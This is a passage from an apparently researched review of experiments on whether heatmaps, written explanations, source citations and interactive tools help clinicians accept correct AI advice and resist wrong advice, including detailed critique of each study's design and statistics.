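The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost when using the biased models, a difference that was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). This is discouraging because the heatmaps looked different when the model was wrong. An explanation can contain a warning that clinicians overlook or don't know how to interpret. The models' age matters little here because the researchers built in the errors.

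In *Care to Explain?* (Radiology, 2024), Prinster and colleagues showed 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI. Each suggestion came with an explanation, either the important regions marked on the image or similar images from past cases. When the suggestion was right, physicians were 92.8% accurate with marked regions and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, they were 23.6% accurate with marked regions and 26.1% with similar images.

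Marked regions therefore helped physicians accept correct suggestions but did not measurably help them reject wrong ones. Physicians also agreed with the AI faster when it marked regions, whether or not its suggestion was right. The low accuracy on wrong suggestions can't all be attributed to the explanations, because the experiment compared two explanations with each other, not with a suggestion without an explanation. Some of those X-rays may also have been hard to read even without AI.

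### Reading the same scans twice

A newer heatmap result looks far better. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM and then again with the heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and reading took about 25% less time. Each radiologist made about 30 errors on the first reading and one on the second.

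The order of the readings makes these figures very hard to interpret. A radiologist who looks at an image again may notice something new, remember a doubtful spot or reach the same conclusion faster, even without a heatmap. The researchers don't mention a gap of several weeks for the radiologists to forget the images, a random reading order or a separate group that read the images twice without heatmaps. The improvement could therefore come entirely from the heatmaps or largely from practice.

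The heatmaps may also have shown radiologists the model's conclusion. A radiologist who knows that a very accurate model has marked a spot as cancer can do well by agreeing with it, even if they learn nothing from the shape of the marked region. A third condition, with the model's prediction but no heatmap, would have separated the effect of knowing the prediction from the effect of seeing the heatmap.

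This study could not have shown much about wrong advice either. The model made only seven mistakes, all missed cancers, on a test set that also contained 912 images. Those images came from 24 patients, an average of 38 each. If the radiologists read the same set, many of the images they saw were neighbouring slices of the same lungs, so the set provided much less independent evidence than 912 images from different patients would.

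A fairer test would have half the radiologists start with the heatmaps and half without them, then swap after several weeks. Researchers would also need to include enough images that the model gets wrong.

### Explanations in words

In August 2026, Orson Xu and colleagues published a trial in *Nature Medicine* that compared several kinds of explanation for skin images. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports nearly 800 participants, from members of the public to primary care physicians. The explanations included heatmaps, similar images and text written by a language model, according to VietNamNet's *AI y tế hỗ trợ chẩn đoán bệnh nhưng không thay thế*. The public judged whether a mole might be cancerous, while the physicians had the harder task of suggesting which skin diseases a patient might have.

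Every form of AI help made members of the public more accurate, but mainly because they followed the AI. Written explanations also made them more likely to accept a wrong conclusion and more confident in it. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) adds that people often found vague or generic reasons more convincing. The physicians were better at resisting wrong advice, and they did best when they saw only the model's prediction, with no explanation.

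Xu attributes the contrast to expertise, saying in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner." This is plausible because a physician can compare a written reason with a diagnosis they have already considered, whereas a beginner may use it to form a first opinion. But the two groups also had different tasks, so the trial can't show how much of the contrast is due to training.

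In both groups, people relied more on the AI when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. When the AI was wrong, seeing its suggestion first led to worse results. Software could therefore ask clinicians to enter a diagnosis before it shows them the AI's. That would be little trouble in a clinic where the doctor has time to think, but it would be hard to justify for an alarm that needs an immediate response.

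Another experiment suggests that written explanations can help physicians. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested how the format of a language model's explanation affects physicians' diagnoses in radiology cases. Physicians who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw the model's answer without an explanation (P = 0.040), and 9.7% more accurate than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

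The two results don't necessarily conflict. A radiologist can compare each claim in a step-by-step account of a scan with the image, while a general statement about a skin disease leaves a family doctor much less to check. The physicians, tasks and models also differed. The gain in radiology is barely statistically significant, and an average gain could also come from physicians accepting correct diagnoses more readily.

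Misleading explanations seem to harm beginners in medicine, while correct ones seem not to help them. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and correct ones brought no significant improvement over having no explanation. Among students who saw misleading explanations, confidence also did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

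### Citations and the physicians who believed them

Chanda and colleagues carried out the most detailed experiment on source citations. They built CORA, a retrieval-augmented tool that draws on dermatology guidelines and a textbook. Its language model was Llama 4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries who worked in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, producing 736 decisions.

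For each question, a physician went through three steps:

1. The physician answered without help.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, and marked each passage as supporting that answer or not.
3. The physician kept the first answer or changed it.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones, while 498 answers stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. Of the physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

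This is a large gain, but the physicians would have scored higher, at 87.5%, by accepting all of CORA's answers, which were right for 644 of the 736 decisions. A physician who always chose correctly between their own answer and CORA's would have scored 94.0%.

The physicians adopted correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%). Within these averages, results differed greatly between answers whose citations seemed to support them and answers whose citations did not.

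| | No citation seemed supportive | At least one citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice adopted | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Wrong advice resisted | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

When CORA gave a wrong answer and none of its citations seemed to support it, physicians who had been right almost always kept their answer. When at least one citation did seem to support it, 15 of 23 switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

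It would be unfair to call those 15 decisions careless, because changing one's answer was usually the correct choice when a citation seemed supportive. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 such disagreements in the table. Physicians were arguably too sceptical when no citation seemed supportive. CORA was right in 50 of those 75 disagreements, and they rejected 33 of its correct answers. An apparently supportive citation was a useful signal on average, but physicians couldn't use it to identify which of the supported answers were wrong.

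A passage can't prove a wrong answer, so the physicians must have seen support that wasn't there. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the passages were about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence to settle the question. Partly supported claims, which are common even in newer models' answers, can lead to the same mistake. Chanda and colleagues also cite an experiment in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's stated trust in a language model's answers. The participants were not experts, and the researchers didn't measure their decisions.

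### Limits of the citation experiment

Every physician saw citations, so the experiment can't isolate their effect. The gain in accuracy could have come from CORA's answers, the passages or just a second chance to think, as with the lung scans. The experiment also can't show whether physicians would have resisted wrong advice more or less often if CORA had shown only its answer.

The physicians themselves judged whether a citation was supportive, after they had seen CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the passage more generously, in which case the willingness to change shaped the judgement about the citation. The researchers had told the physicians to judge the passages independently of whether they thought the answer was right, but the physicians may not have done so.

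The result about wrong advice is also based on only 48 decisions, 23 of them with a seemingly supportive citation. The resistance rate was 34.8% for those 23 decisions (95% confidence interval 17.2% to 52.6%) and 92.0% for the other 25 (79.2% to 100%). The intervals are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size is uncertain.

The questions were easier for the tool than many real ones would be. Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient, less than half of the original collection. The questions also came with a list of possible answers, which clinicians don't have when they see real patients.

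Checking was also easier because the software highlighted the sentences related to the question and made physicians rate each passage before they could continue. Doctors on a busy ward might skip the passages and miss the support that led these physicians to correct themselves, or the lack of support that led them to resist. The software also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook. Doctors who see a famous guideline's name may defer to it more readily than these physicians did to an anonymous passage.

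Chanda and colleagues propose a better experiment, in which researchers would control both the answer and the evidence. The researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, passages that only match its subject, passages that contradict it, or no passages. If physicians abandoned their own correct answers more often when a wrong answer came with a passage that only matched its subject than when it came with no passage, the citation would be the cause.

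### Checking interactively

Some tools let clinicians explore the evidence instead of presenting one finished explanation. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested one such tool, AICare, in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*. AICare plots the patient's predicted risk at each visit and lists the most influential inputs. Clinicians can open any input to see how it has changed. The tool also compares the patient with others and includes a short text from a language model.

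Sixteen clinicians took part, 13 in kidney medicine and three in obstetrics. They estimated the risk that a dialysis patient would die within a year, or that a pregnant patient would give birth too early. Each assessed five cases with AICare and five with an ordinary summary of the same records, and the order varied between clinicians.

Clinicians found the work less demanding with AICare, and their average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale (P = 0.018). The researchers compared accuracy only for the eight clinicians at one of the kidney departments.

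| | Ordinary summary | AICare |
|---|---|---|
| All eight clinicians | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Five senior clinicians | 56.0% | 80.0% |
| Three junior clinicians | 73.3% | 60.0% |

With five cases per clinician, the overall improvement was from 25 to 29 correct answers out of 40, which could easily be chance (P = 0.619). The apparent harm to junior clinicians, who got 9 of 15 cases right instead of 11, could also easily be chance. The study is too small to show that AICare helps experts and misleads beginners, or to rule out a substantial benefit or harm to accuracy. It does show another rise in confidence, but without evidence of better decisions.

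In screen recordings of 12 clinicians, the nine senior clinicians inspected points on the risk curve 2.13 times on average, compared with 0.60 times for the three junior ones. The senior clinicians also paged through the list of inputs more often and moved more between the patient's history and current values. One chief physician described using AICare as "a process of verification and comparison". The senior clinicians took slightly longer per case with AICare than without it, but the difference was not significant.

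Zhu and colleagues call this behaviour adversarial verification, meaning that experts test the AI's logic against their own. Moving a cursor over a curve is only indirect evidence of that, because a clinician might do it out of curiosity or while looking for confirmation. The model had predicted some of the cases wrongly, but the accuracy figures combine these with the others, so it's unclear whether the clinicians who checked more also caught more errors. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the explanations, since the ordinary summary had neither predictions nor interactive charts.

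An interactive tool, unlike a fixed chart, lets clinicians follow up a doubt. The Norwegian clinicians who replayed a stretch of video used their risk graph in this way. But this helps only if clinicians do it, and in this small group the least experienced did it least.

### How far the three methods can be compared

The experiments don't show how SHAP, heatmaps and citations rank in helping or misleading clinicians, because they measured different outcomes and compared the explanations with different alternatives.

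| Experiment | Explanation | Compared with | Outcome | Separate result for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* | SHAP chart, with or without a clinical interpretation | The result alone | Acceptance | No |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Heatmap | The prediction alone | Accuracy | Yes |
| Lung CT study | Grad-CAM heatmap | An earlier reading without it | Accuracy and time | No |
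| Chanda and colleagues | Source citations | An earlier answer without AI | Accuracy and reliance | Yes |

Of these four, only the SHAP experiment and the one by Jabbour and colleagues isolate the effect of the explanation. They measured different outcomes, so they can't show whether a chart that moves doctors further towards the software's advice is better or worse than a heatmap that adds 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. The citation experiment has the best measure of reliance but no group without citations, so its resistance rate of 34.8% isn't evidence that citations are more dangerous than heatmaps. The kind of wrong advice also differed, because Jabbour and colleagues built biased models on purpose, whereas CORA's errors weren't introduced deliberately.

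A direct comparison would have to use the same clinicians, cases and errors, and include a group that sees only the AI's answer. Not every case suits every method, but researchers could at least compare each method with the AI's answer alone and calculate the same two rates.

Such experiments have to be large because accurate tools rarely give wrong advice to a clinician who was right. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the resistance rate from 65% to 50%, researchers would need about 170 decisions in each group where the clinician was right and the tool was wrong. Only 6.5% of decisions in the citation experiment were of this kind, so each group would have to make about 2,600 decisions in total. At 16 questions per physician, two groups would require more than 320 physicians.

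Planting errors, as Jabbour and colleagues did with their biased models, reduces that number. But clinicians who see a wrong answer every few cases may become more suspicious of the tool than they would be of one that had been right all week.
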